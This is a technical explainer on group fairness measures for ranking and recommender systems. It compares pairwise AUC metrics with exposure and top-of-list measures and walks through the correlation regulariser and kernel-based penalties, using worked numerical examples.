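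An audit can also report several measures together. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, reports the difference between within-group AUCs, the differences in error rates at a threshold, and two measures of calibration within each group, without claiming that a model can satisfy them all. The error rates would expose the bank's problem at 0.85. But for a small group of items with few clicks, the comparison of true positive rates would be imprecise.

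Pfohl and colleagues' argument applies more easily to intra-group AUC than to inter-group AUC. They assume that accurate predictions serve every group, and they justify this for cases where a decision-maker can help everyone whose predicted risk warrants it. A hospital may be able to treat every patient above a certain risk, but only one item can be first in a feed, so an item from group 0 in that position keeps out one from group 1.

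## Comparison with exposure and top-of-list measures

Most fairness measures for rankings are based on the scarce places near the top of a feed. They count how many of a group's items reach the first ten places, or weight each place by the attention it attracts. The pairwise metrics are based on comparisons between items. Beutel and colleagues' theorem, mentioned earlier, connects the two approaches by deriving equal average positions from equal accuracies.

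### From accuracy to position

The proof is short. If a clicked item in a set of n candidates outranks a share s of its n − 1 rivals, then

position = n − (n − 1) · s

The proof averages this over all queries in which users clicked an item from the group, and replaces s with the group's overall accuracy. Two groups with the same accuracy then get the same average position.

That substitution works only if the ranker's accuracy has nothing to do with the size of the candidate set. Suppose half of each group's clicks come from sets of 11 candidates and half from sets of 101:

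| | Accuracy in sets of 11 | Accuracy in sets of 101 | Mean accuracy | Positions | Mean position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 and 101 | 51 |
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 11 and 1 | 6 |

Averaged over queries, the groups have equal accuracy, but group 0's wanted items are 45 places lower. Both groups have the same mix of set sizes here, so equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal positions even when set size is unrelated to group. The ranker also has to be equally accurate in small and large sets. A real gap would be smaller, but a ranker could easily do well on one group's items in narrow requests with few candidates and badly in broad ones.

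The theorem holds if every pair, rather than every query, counts equally and the two groups' candidate sets have the same mean size. With this weighting, group 0 has 10 correct pairs out of 110, an accuracy of 0.09, and group 1 has 100 out of 110, or 0.91. The mean position is exactly 1 + (mean set size − 1) · (1 − accuracy), which gives 51 for group 0 and 6 for group 1.

The randomised-pair experiment has the opposite bias. Two random draws have a 2/11 chance of including the wanted item in a small set and a 2/101 chance in a large one, so small sets supply about nine times as many usable pairs. The estimates would be 0.90 for group 0 and 0.10 for group 1, making the group with the worse positions look far better. Weighting each recorded pair by the number of pairs in its candidate set, which is 55 for the small sets and 5,050 for the large ones, corrects this.

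The theorem also concerns the overall accuracies A(0,:) and A(1,:), so meeting the intra-group and inter-group criteria does not guarantee equal positions. In the earlier hiring example, both criteria hold, but overall accuracy is 78% for the larger group and 62% for the smaller one. With 100 competing items, wanted items from the larger group rank 23rd on average and those from the smaller group rank 39th.

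### Two wanted items in one list

The position formula counts every item that the clicked item outranks, whereas pairwise accuracy counts only the unclicked ones. The two counts agree when a query has a single click, because all the rivals are then unclicked, but they can differ when it has two.

Suppose a and a′ belong to group 0, b and b′ belong to group 1, and the ranker returns the order a, b, a′, b′. The user clicks a and b. Both clicked items outrank both unclicked ones, so all four pairwise accuracies are 1. To turn positions into exposure, many measures use a logarithmic discount, which gives position k the weight

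1 / log₂(k + 1)

The four places then have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43. If the ranker returns this order for every such query, item a always gets an exposure of 1 and item b only 0.63, although users want both. The pairwise metrics don't capture this difference because they never compare two clicked items.

How much this matters depends on how many items a user wants. If a screen shows ten items, each with an independent 5% chance of being clicked, about 32% of lists get exactly one click and 9% get two or more, so the problem rarely arises within the displayed list. But among 500 candidates with the same click rate, the user wants about 25, too many to fit on one screen.

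The pairwise metrics also ignore where in the list a mistake occurs. Swapping a clicked item with an unclicked neighbour changes the order of one pair, whether the two items are at the top or the bottom. With a logarithmic discount, a swap between first and second place moves 0.37 units of exposure from one item to the other, while a swap between ninth and tenth moves 0.012, about thirty times less.

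### Measures that ignore what users want

The simplest alternatives ask for statistical parity, so they need group labels but no clicks. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, proposed a family of *prefix measures*, which compare the top of the list with the whole list at several cut-offs. Their *normalised discounted difference* is

One top-of-list measure compares group 1's share of the top k items with its share of the whole list, at k = 10, 20, 30, and so on. It multiplies the absolute difference at each k by 1/log₂ k, which gives more weight to the top of the list, then sums the results and divides by a constant Z.

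Z is the largest possible sum for a list of that length and composition, so the result ranges from 0 (fair) to 1. Two variants replace the difference in shares with a difference in ratios or with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) notes that only the divergence version can handle more than two groups.

For example, suppose a list has 30 items, ten of them from group 1, with one of those ten in the first ten places and four in the first twenty. The measure is 0.42. If all ten were at the bottom, it would rise only to 0.74, because the formula gives its highest value when the smaller group is at the top. Because the measure uses absolute differences, it also doesn't show which group is ranked higher.

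Zehlike and colleagues' *FA\*IR* (2017) replaces the distance with a significance test. An auditor sets a target share p for the protected group and tests whether any prefix of the list has significantly fewer items from that group than random draws with probability p would give. With p = 0.5, a list whose first five items all come from the other group fails at the 5% level, because five random draws would all come from that group about 3% of the time. Unlike the prefix measures, the test does not penalise a list for having too many protected items.

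*Attention-weighted rank fairness*, from Sapiezynski and colleagues, compares a group's share of total attention with a target share. In the order a, b, a′, b′, group 1 supplies half of the items but gets 41% of the attention under a logarithmic discount.

*Pairwise statistical parity* is the measure closest to inter-group AUC. For one item drawn from each group, it is the probability that the group 1 item ranks higher minus the probability of the reverse. In the same order, the group 1 item wins one of the four pairs, so the value is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. Beutel and colleagues use nearly the same quantity in their analysis under the name "exposure", the probability that one group's item outranks the other's regardless of what the user prefers. Unlike the exposure measures in the rest of the literature, theirs does not weight positions.

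All these measures flag a group's lower rank as possible unfairness, even when users want its items less often. This is appropriate if the platform thinks its click data are biased or wants each group to have a set share of the audience. In a personalised feed, acting on these measures means some users see items they don't want.

### Exposure in proportion to relevance

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, proposed a framework for limiting how a ranking distributes exposure. One of their criteria takes account of merit by requiring each group's exposure to be proportional to its relevance:

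Exposure(0) / Relevance(0) = Exposure(1) / Relevance(1)

Exposure here is the average position weight of the group's items, and relevance is their average value to the user. In the order a, b, a′, b′, with relevance 1 for clicked items and 0 for the others, both groups have an average relevance of 0.5. Group 0's exposure is 0.75 and group 1's is 0.53, so group 1 gets 0.71 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as group 0. A second criterion, which counts only the exposure of relevant items, gives a ratio of 0.63.

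Under the first criterion, a group can have its full share of exposure even when the ranker gives it to items that nobody wants. Intra-group AUC does not have this weakness. For example, the order a′, b, a, b′ puts group 0's unwanted item first and its wanted item third. Group 0's total exposure is the same and the ratio is still 0.71, but A(0,0) falls from 1 to 0.

Both criteria also need relevance on an absolute scale. Suppose the average relevance is 0.2 in group 0 and 0.1 in group 1, so group 0 should get twice the exposure. If every relevance value is shifted up by 1, the averages become 1.2 and 1.1, and the groups should get almost the same exposure. The AUC does not need a relevance scale because it uses only whether clicked items rank above unclicked ones.

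A single list usually cannot satisfy a proportional rule, because attention falls from one place to the next more steeply than relevance does. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum's *Equity of Attention* (2018) therefore applies the rule over a sequence of rankings. Each item's cumulative attention should be proportional to its cumulative relevance, and the system may reorder today's list to make up for yesterday's. *Privacy-Preserving Fair Item Ranking* (2023) writes the deviation as

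Σ | Aᵢ − Rᵢ |

where Aᵢ is the attention that item i has accumulated and Rᵢ its accumulated relevance.

Biega and colleagues' measure uses the system's relevance predictions, so an auditor does not need to collect relevance judgments for every item. This also makes the measure poor at detecting the problem that inter-group AUC targets. If the ranker predicts a click probability of 0.03 for group 1's items when the true value is 0.05, the measure counts the resulting low exposure as deserved.

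Diaz, Mitra and colleagues' *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) starts from the principle that equally relevant items should get equal expected exposure. Their target is the exposure that items would get from an ideal system, one that always puts more relevant items first and orders ties at random. *Expected exposure loss* is the squared distance between the actual exposures ε and the target ε*:

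‖ε − ε*‖² = ‖ε‖² − 2 ε·ε* + ‖ε*‖²

The first term on the right measures how unevenly the system distributes exposure, and the second measures how much of it goes to relevant items. A system could reduce the first term by shuffling the whole list, but less exposure would then go to relevant items. A fixed order cannot match the target exposure when two items are equally relevant, because one of them has to come first. Varying the order between requests can even out their exposure.

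The table shows what happens if the ranker alternates between the rankings a, b, a′, b′ and b, a, b′, a′. The last two rows apply the measures to groups instead of single items, as *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* does. The last row also scales attention and relevance so that each adds up to 1.

| | Always a, b, a′, b′ | Alternating | Fair value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pairwise accuracies | all 1 | all 1 | equal |
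| Pairwise statistical parity | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure per unit of relevance, group 1 to group 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected exposure loss | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Amortised attention, deviation | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

The repair changes every measure except pairwise accuracy and Biega and colleagues' original sum over single items. With the same scaling, that sum is 0.73 in both columns, because no order gives a and b half of all attention each, which is what they would deserve.

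These measures also need a model of how people read a list, and the result depends on it. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) describes a shared task at TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems, that used a *cascade* model. A user reads from the top, moves on to the next item with probability γ, and may stop at an item that satisfies them. The exposure of the item in position i is

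γ^(i−1) · (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ... (1 − pᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability of stopping at each earlier item. If γ is 0.9 and the user stops at a wanted item half of the time, b's exposure is 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45 instead of 0.63.

Exposure also depends on layout. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2023) cites eye-tracking research in which people looking at grids skipped whole rows and paid more attention to the middle. On a narrow phone screen, some services cut each row short and others move the extra items to the next row, so the same ranking can give a group different exposure on two devices. The pairwise metrics don't model how people view the page, so they are easier to compare across devices but cannot show that a layout hides a group's items.

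### Do the measures agree?

Raj and Ekstrand computed most of these measures on the same data in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*. One experiment used the GoodReads data described earlier, with women authors as the protected group. Women wrote about 8% of the books whose author's gender was known. The recommendations came from four standard algorithms, one based on similar users, one based on similar items, and two that learn a numerical profile of each user and book. The other experiments used 42 search systems that research teams submitted to TREC's 2019 and 2020 tasks on scholarly articles, with groups based on the economic development of the authors' countries.

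Raj and Ekstrand could compute the pairwise metrics only on GoodReads, where they could score sampled unrated books as negatives. The TREC teams had submitted ranked lists without the scores or the complete order of the documents, so nobody could compare a relevant document with those the list left out. An outside auditor of a commercial feed has the same problem because the feed shows only the top-ranked items.

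The prefix measures were dropped for other reasons. They score a list as perfectly fair if it has fewer than ten items whose group is known, and Z is hard to compute when some labels are missing.

Raj and Ekstrand then ordered the systems from fairest to least fair by each remaining measure and compared the orders using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. They found no clear overall match, and measures that gave similar orders on one dataset often gave different orders on another. The two measures whose orders matched most consistently were expected exposure loss and attention-weighted rank fairness with equal exposure as its target.

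Four algorithms form only six pairs, so the GoodReads result alone is weak evidence about any two measures. The TREC experiments had up to 23 systems and are better evidence, but they did not include the pairwise metrics. The published version of the study, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2022), adds an analysis of how the measures respond to design choices. According to its summary of the results, nearly all of them changed with the assumed probability that a user stops reading. Measures built as ratios also changed with the length of the list. In this version, the most consistent pair was Zehlike and colleagues' test and attention-weighted rank fairness, a change from the earlier version.

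They recommend attention-weighted rank fairness for a single list. For parity over many lists, they recommend the first term of expected exposure loss, and for fairness relative to relevance, they recommend the whole loss, because these measures can handle several groups and uncertain group membership. They suggest amortised attention where relevance data are sparse. None of the measures they recommend is pairwise.

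Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021), in *Measuring Group Advantage*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They studied only parity measures and assumed that an advantaged group's chance of filling a place is highest at the top of the list and never rises further down, with the reverse pattern for a disadvantaged group. They proved that, under this assumption, the prefix, exposure and pairwise parity measures all reach their minimum when every item is equally likely to be in any place, so minimizing one also minimizes the others.

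The two results are compatible because measures that share a minimum can still order two systems differently when both are far from it. The studies also cover different measures, since Raj and Ekstrand included several that use relevance. Real rankings can also break the assumption. In the earlier feed example, the ranker put half of one group's wanted items at the very top and the other half far down. Parity measures with different cut-offs can disagree about which group such a list favours.

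Kuhlman and colleagues check the assumption on data by estimating how often the protected group fills each place, fitting the closest steadily rising or falling curve, and testing whether the data differ significantly from it. They applied this test to rankings of American football quarterbacks by about 90 experts over 15 weeks, with the sport's two conferences as the groups. The test found no significant difference in ten of the weeks, but this is weak evidence for the assumption, because that result is likely when data are few.

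In simulations where the protected group was 20% of the candidates and ranked entirely last, pairwise parity reached its maximum unfairness score, while most of the other measures reached about half of theirs. Kuhlman and colleagues therefore recommend the pairwise measure for auditing, especially when the protected group is small. For removing bias, they consider most of the other measures just as good.

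### Thirteen properties

Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, compared the formulas themselves. They set out 13 properties that one might want from a measure and checked 11 measures against them. Pairwise statistical parity satisfied seven of the eight properties that apply to it:

- It shows which group is ahead.
- It has fixed upper and lower limits.
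- It improves for the protected group whenever one of its items swaps places with a higher item from the other group.
- It gives a random order the fair value on average.
- Its extreme values do not depend on the length of the list.
- They do not depend on the sizes of the groups.
- They are equally far from the fair value in both directions.

No other measure in the study had the last three properties. A hypothetical list of 100 items, ten of them from group 1, shows why they matter. The difference in average exposure at a logarithmic discount is −0.06 if group 1 is entirely at the bottom and 0.27 if it is entirely at the top. Pairwise parity gives −1 and 1, respectively. A reader who saw the −0.06 without knowing the group's size could think the list was nearly fair, when it is the worst possible list for group 1.

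Pairwise parity lacks *deepness*, which requires a swap near the top of a list to count for more than one near the bottom. The exposure measures have this property, but Schumacher and colleagues suspect that the logarithmic weights that provide it also make the measures' extreme values shift with list length and group size. If so, a measure cannot easily be both comparable across lists and sensitive to the top, and an auditor needs to decide which matters more.

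The remaining properties concern relevance, which parity measures ignore, and lists that cover only part of a population. Schumacher and colleagues apply pairwise parity only where the list ranks everyone, such as all the applicants for a job. In a recommender, if retrieval finds only one item from group 1 and the ranker puts it first, pairwise parity reaches its maximum in favour of group 1. Unlike inter-group AUC, the exposure measures account for the items that retrieval missed, because they divide a group's exposure by its size in the whole catalogue.

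Their test on real data confirms the problem with relevance scales. They used rankings of Wikipedia articles by how much editing work each needed, and added a constant to all the relevance scores. For two of the five queries, all four relevance-based exposure measures switched from showing the protected group as favoured to showing it as disfavoured.

The study did not test the click-based AUCs, but some of its results also apply to them. An inter-group AUC lies between 0 and 1 whatever the length of the list or the sizes of the groups, and it gives a swap at the top of the list the same weight as one at the bottom. Parity's result for random orders also holds, because random scores give 0.5 in all four cells.

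### Recent work on the measures

Later research has mostly made choosing a measure look harder. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, found that researchers often propose fairness measures without analysing their limits. For some measures, it is unclear which recommendations would score best or worst, or whether the formula fails in some cases, for example by dividing by zero.

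*Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) examines measures that combine fairness and relevance in one number, including amortised attention. For each dataset, it computes the Pareto frontier, a curve showing the best fairness that any recommendations could reach at each level of relevance. A system's score is its distance from a chosen point on that curve. In tests on six datasets, with four recommenders and three methods of reordering their output for fairness, existing measures tracked this distance inconsistently.

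Simple averages can mislead in the same way. In one of the study's illustrations, model A averages 0.55 across relevance and fairness and model C averages 0.50, but C is much closer to the middle of the frontier (a distance of 0.376, against 0.582 for A). The study covers exposure of individual items, so it is evidence against using amortised attention as an overall score, but it is not direct evidence about AUC gaps. It still supports reporting an inter-group gap next to the overall AUC instead of merging them.

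Group averages can also hide differences between individuals. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) measured how evenly recommendation quality was spread across users. They tested four language models as recommenders, with two prompts each, on film, job and music data. For one model on the film data, the Gini index, which is 0 for perfect equality, was 0.130 between groups of users and 0.705 between individual users. The study concerns users, but averages over item groups can hide the same kind of difference, as in the feed example with wanted items in first and 61st place.

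### Which measure for which question

The measures suit different questions and need different data, so part of their disagreement is to be expected:

| Question | Measure | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does a group fill its target share of the top places, whatever users want? | Prefix measures, Zehlike and colleagues' test, attention-weighted rank fairness | The list, group labels and a target share |
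| Do one group's items usually rank above the other's, whatever users want? | Pairwise statistical parity | The order of the whole candidate set and group labels |
| Does a group get attention in proportion to the relevance of its items? | Singh and Joachims' ratios, or amortised attention over many lists | Relevance on a meaningful scale and a reading model |
| Do equally relevant items get equal attention over repeated requests? | Expected exposure loss | Relevance grades, a reading model and several lists per query |
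| When a user wants an item, does it outrank unwanted items from its own group? | Intra-group AUC | Randomised pairs with clicks, and the ranker's scores |
| When a user wants an item, does it outrank unwanted items from the other group? | Inter-group AUC | The same |

For a feed, a platform can also measure how much exposure an item gets when the user wants it, which combines the concerns of the exposure measures and the AUCs. If the platform records the ranks of clicked items in the randomised experiment described earlier, it can average their position weights for each group. In the earlier example with 101 candidates, where all four AUCs were 0.70, this average is 0.58 for group 0 and 0.20 for group 1 under a logarithmic discount.

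## The correlation regulariser, step by step

When these measures show that a trained ranker places one group's wanted items too low, a platform can try to fix the problem by changing the training. Beutel and colleagues do this with a *regulariser*, a term added to the training loss that penalises the model for an unwanted property. Here the property is a correlation between the margin in a pair (the clicked item's score minus the unclicked item's) and the groups of the two items.

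### The objective

Training looks for the model parameters that minimise

Σ L(prediction, outcome) + |Corr(A, B)|

The sum runs over the ordinary click log, one item at a time. L is the loss that the ranker already uses, such as the squared error of its click and engagement predictions. The correlation runs over the pairs from the randomised experiment, in which the user clicked exactly one of two items j and j′. With y = 1 for a click and s for an item's group (0 or 1),

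A = (score(j) − score(j′)) · (y(j) − y(j′))

B = (s(j) − s(j′)) · (y(j) − y(j′))

The click difference is 1 if the user clicked j and −1 if the user clicked j′, so whichever item the log lists first, A is the margin and B is the clicked item's group minus the unclicked item's. B is therefore 1 if the clicked item is in group 1 and the unclicked item is in group 0, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if both items are in the same group.

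### One training step

Neural networks learn from small random batches of data. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, an earlier paper on classifiers, compute a similar correlation on such batches. For a ranker, one step looks like this:

1. Draw a batch of logged examples and compute the usual loss on them.
2. Draw a batch of recorded pairs, about half with a clicked item from group 0 and half with one from group 1. To narrow the inter-group gap, use only pairs with one item from each group.
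3. Run the ranker on both items of every pair and merge its predictions into scores.
4. Compute A and B for each pair, and their correlation over the batch.
5. Add the absolute value of the correlation to the loss from step 1.
6. Adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

Here is an invented batch of four pairs:

| Clicked item | Unclicked item | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
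| group 1, score 0.03 | group 0, score 0.08 | −0.05 | 1 |
| group 1, score 0.09 | group 0, score 0.06 | 0.03 | 1 |
| group 0, score 0.09 | group 1, score 0.04 | 0.05 | −1 |
| group 0, score 0.05 | group 1, score 0.04 | 0.01 | −1 |

The correlation is −0.53, so the penalty is 0.53. The minus sign means group 1 is behind, but the loss uses only the absolute value.

In all four pairs, the penalty pushes the group 1 item's score up and the group 0 item's score down. This helps the clicked item in the first two pairs, but in the last two it helps the item the user ignored, even though the ranker had ordered those pairs correctly. The usual loss counteracts this because it still trains the ranker to predict clicks.

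Small batches make the penalty noisy. With 100 pairs, the measured correlation averages about 0.08 in absolute value even when the true correlation is zero. These errors vary in direction from batch to batch, so their effects mostly cancel out over many steps.

### Why it suits a ranker trained item by item

The ranker still scores one item at a time. The penalty runs the same model on two items and compares the results, so engineers can keep the model's structure, its usual loss and its click log. The merging formula must be differentiable, so that the training algorithm can calculate how the click and engagement predictions affect the merged score. A weighted formula like Shopee's meets this condition. The penalty can't correct a rule that reorders items after scoring, because that rule's effects don't appear in A.

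The regulariser requires group labels only for the training pairs. Beutel and colleagues know the group of only a small percentage of items, so they cannot use methods that adjust each list by group at serving time. Instead, the penalty trains the ranker to change how it uses other inputs associated with group membership, such as topic or an author's history.

The group labels on the training pairs do need to be accurate. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* reports an experiment that flipped up to half of the group labels in training data on income and on deepfake detection. As the share of wrong labels grew, existing fairness methods left larger AUC gaps on the test data. Errors matter most for a rare group. If a group makes up 0.2% of items and a labelling tool wrongly assigns 1% of all other items to it, the wrong items outnumber the right ones by about five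 to one, and the penalty would mostly compare majority items with each other.

### What the penalty measures

Suppose a batch contains only inter-group pairs, half of them with a clicked item from each group. B is 1 in half of the pairs and −1 in the other half, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Let m₁ be the mean margin when the clicked item is from group 1, and m₀ the mean margin when it is from group 0. The covariance of A and B is the average of A · B, which is m₁/2 − m₀/2. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

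Corr(A, B) = (m₁ − m₀) / 2σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the margin over all the pairs. In the invented batch, m₁ is −0.01, m₀ is 0.03 and σ is 0.0374, which gives −0.53 again.

Because the correlation is divided by σ, the ranker can't reduce the penalty by shrinking all its scores. Dividing every score by ten also divides m₁, m₀ and σ by ten, so the correlation stays the same. A penalty on the covariance alone would fall to a tenth of its value, even though the order of every list would not change.

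Shifting one group's scores reduces the penalty. In the earlier example with normal distributions, group 1's scores are half a point too low. The mean margins are 1.5 for clicks on group 0 and 0.5 for clicks on group 1, and σ is 1.5, so the penalty is 0.33. Adding 0.5 to every group 1 score makes both means 1.0 and the penalty zero. The same shift closed the inter-group gap.

In every inter-group pair, A · B is the group 1 item's score minus the group 0 item's, whichever of them the user clicked. The correlation is therefore the average of this difference, divided by σ. The clicks matter mainly through the balancing, which gives equal weight to pairs where users clicked the group 1 item and pairs where they clicked the group 0 item. A ranker that scores at random also has an average difference of about zero, so its penalty is about zero too, and ranking quality has to come from the usual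 loss.

Beutel and colleagues balance the pairs so that there is enough data for a meaningful calculation, but balancing also strengthens the penalty. Without balancing, if a share p of the inter-group pairs have a clicked item from group 1, the factor 1/2 in the formula becomes √(p(1 − p)). With p = 0.01 this factor is about 0.1, so the same difference in mean margins would produce a penalty roughly five times smaller.

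Gaps at different levels of engagement can cancel out. If group 1's items rank too low among short visits and too high among long ones, the pooled correlation may be near zero. In such cases, Beutel and colleagues suggest splitting the pairs by engagement level and computing the correlation within each level.

### Zero penalty with a gap, and a penalty without one

The metric counts how many margins are above zero, while the penalty compares their averages. These can disagree completely, as two invented rankers show:

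| | Margins over five inter-group pairs | Mean | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ranker X** | | | |
| Clicked item from group 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.4 | 0 | 4/5 |
| Clicked item from group 1 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.4 | 0 | 1/5 |
| **Ranker Y** | | | |
| Clicked item from group 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, −0.1 | 0.3 | 4/5 |
| Clicked item from group 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.4 | 0 | 4/5 |

Ranker X has an inter-group gap of 0.6, but its penalty is zero because one large margin offsets four small ones. Ranker Y has no gap, but its penalty is 0.6.

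The penalty can miss an AUC gap even without a single extreme pair. In the earlier example with unequal spread, the mean margin is 1 in both kinds of inter-group pair, so the penalty is zero, but the AUCs are 0.92 and 0.68. Equal means guarantee equal AUCs if the margins are normally distributed with the same spread in both kinds of pair. Kallus and Zhou's COMPAS audit came close to meeting this condition, so the penalty would probably have tracked the gap well there.

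Research on classifiers has found the same weakness. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) lists several published counterexamples in which a classifier has zero covariance between its scores and group membership but still accepts the groups at different rates. In one, adding a single extreme point to the data moves the decision boundary a long way. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "does not provably achieve pairwise fairness", but they chose it because it worked well in tests and is easy to use in production.

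Replacing the margin with 1 for a correctly ordered pair and 0 for a wrong one would be more direct. The covariance with B would then be exactly half the inter-group gap, (A(1,0) − A(0,1))/2. But a tiny change in a score usually doesn't change the order of any pair, so the training algorithm would get no signal about which way to move the scores. Passing the margin through a steep S-shaped curve is a compromise, because the curve is smooth but stays near 0 or 1 for most pairs. If the curve is 1/(1 + e^(−margin/0.05)), ranker X's averages are 0.70 and 0.30, much closer to the true accuracies of 0.8 and 0.2 than two equal means are.

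*COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) deals with the same choice in another task, dividing people into clusters that each contain a fair mix of groups. Its covariance penalty matches the fairness gap exactly, because a person either belongs to a cluster or doesn't. Training with these yes-or-no assignments often failed to reduce the gap, but training with smoothed assignments brought it close to zero.

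### Pairs within one group

B is 0 for every pair of items from the same group. If a batch contains only such pairs, B is constant and the correlation is undefined (zero divided by zero). The penalty therefore can't narrow an intra-group gap. Beutel and colleagues write that engineers concerned with *intra*-group fairness can restrict the data to pairs whose items come from different groups. That restriction selects inter-group pairs, and their experiment also applies the penalty to inter-group pairs, so "intra-group" appears to be a slip for "inter-group".

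Leaving same-group pairs in the batch changes what the penalty compares, especially when group 1 is tiny. Nearly every clicked item then has a rival from group 0, whether the clicked item is from group 1 (B = 1) or group 0 (B = 0). With the balanced batch, the penalty therefore mostly compares the margins behind A(1,0) with those behind A(0,0), and A(0,1) has almost no influence.

The penalty would also work within groups if B were the clicked item's group membership, 0 or 1, instead of the difference between the two items' groups. Beutel and colleagues describe B this way in words. For balanced inter-group pairs, the correlation would stay the same. For same-group pairs, it would become the difference between the two groups' mean margins, divided by 2σ. Raising all of group 1's scores wouldn't lower the penalty for these pairs, since both items in a pair would rise together. The ranker would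 have to separate wanted from unwanted items either better in the weaker group or worse in the stronger one.

### Where the penalty came from

The idea began with decisions such as hiring. US employment regulators use an "80% rule", under which the share of applicants accepted from one group should be at least 80% of the share accepted from another. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) wanted to train classifiers to follow such a rule, but a ratio of acceptance rates is hard to optimise because it stays constant when the decision boundary moves without anyone crossing it, just as pairwise accuracy does when scores change without altering the order.

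They therefore limited the covariance between a person's group and that person's signed distance from the boundary:

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) · dᵢ ≤ c

Here zᵢ is the person's group, z̄ is the average of these values, and dᵢ is the distance, which is positive on the accepting side. A smaller c gives a fairer classifier that may be less accurate. Zafar and colleagues also did the reverse, minimising the covariance while letting the classifier's loss rise by at most a chosen percentage. They note that an engineer can rewrite the limit as a penalty in the loss.

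Beutel and colleagues' classification paper used a penalty of that kind, with a correlation instead of a covariance. Their model decided which items on a Google service broke a policy and deserved action, and it wrongly flagged items from some groups too often. The penalty was

λ · |Corr(prediction, group)|

computed only over items that followed the policy, so that it targeted false accusations. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the usual loss.

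They had first tried *adversarial training*, in which a second model is trained to predict the group from the classifier's internal representation while the classifier is trained to prevent this. It reduced the ratio between the groups' false positive rates from 1.44 to 1.04, but adversarial training is often unstable. The correlation penalty reduced the ratio to 1.05 without a second model and was more stable.

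To adapt the penalty for recommenders, Beutel and colleagues replaced the prediction with the margin, the group with the difference between two items' groups, and the policy-following items with pairs from the randomised experiment. They also dropped λ.

### Comparing whole distributions

Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, a paper with Beutel as an author, replace the correlation with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a measure of how much two whole distributions differ. For a recommender, it compares the set X of margins from one kind of pair with the set Y from the other:

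MMD = (average similarity within X) + (average similarity within Y) − 2 · (average similarity between X and Y)

The similarity of two margins a and b is exp(−(a − b)²/l²). It is 1 when the margins are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the *kernel length* l. If X and Y are identical, the MMD is zero. For ranker X above, with l = 0.2, the average similarity is 0.68 within each set and 0.27 between them, so the MMD is 0.82, although the correlation is zero.

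On the Adult census data, the kernel penalty cut the difference in false positive rates between men and women from 0.12 to below 0.01 while keeping accuracy above 83%, compared with 84.5% without a penalty. The correlation penalty never got the difference below 0.02. Prost and colleagues suggest that the correlation matches only the mean and variance of the two sets. The formula above implies that it matches only the means, since the variance appears only in the divisor. Sets with equal means and very different variances have a correlation of zero.

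The kernel penalty also did better than the correlation penalty in two Google products. With the correlation penalty, a production classifier's false positive rate was 5.22 times as high for the protected group as for the majority. With the kernel penalty, it was 2.82 times as high. In a recommender, the pairwise gap with the kernel penalty was about a third of the gap with the correlation penalty.

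The MMD has the disadvantage of depending on the scale of the scores. Dividing all of ranker X's scores by ten, with l fixed, would cut the MMD from 0.82 to 0.00003 without changing any list. The usual loss discourages this because the ranker would no longer predict clicks accurately. Prost and colleagues got good results on the census data with l between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the predictions, so an engineer has to choose l again for a model whose scores have a different spread.

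### Penalties on popularity and exposure

Other researchers have applied similar penalties to popularity, which has no natural groups. *Connecting User and Item Perspectives in Popularity Debiasing for Collaborative Recommendation* (2020) takes pairs of items, one that a user has interacted with and one that the user has not, and correlates the margin between their scores with the popularity of the first item. It penalises the model if the margin tends to be larger for popular items. This needs no live experiment, but it treats every item without an interaction as unwanted, even though users are less likely to have come across unpopular items.

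The survey *Fairness in Graph Mining* (2022) describes a penalty based on the correlation between item scores and item popularity, calculated only over items that users wanted. The penalty can therefore detect when popular wanted items score above unpopular wanted ones, which pairs of clicked and unclicked items can't show. But the scores come from many users' lists, so it may also respond to differences between users that don't affect the order of any list.

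*Interplay between Upsampling and Regularization for Provider Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2020) penalises the squared difference between a minority group's share of the total predicted relevance in a batch and its share of the catalogue. If the group supplies 10% of the items and receives 7% of the relevance, the penalty is 0.03² = 0.0009. This is a form of statistical parity.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues object in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) that pairwise metrics don't account for the extra attention that top places get. They add C · ½(difference in average exposure between groups)² to a ranking loss, where C is a weight the engineer sets. An item's exposure is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials in the list, so in a list of two items with scores of 1 and 0, the exposures are 0.73 and 0.27.

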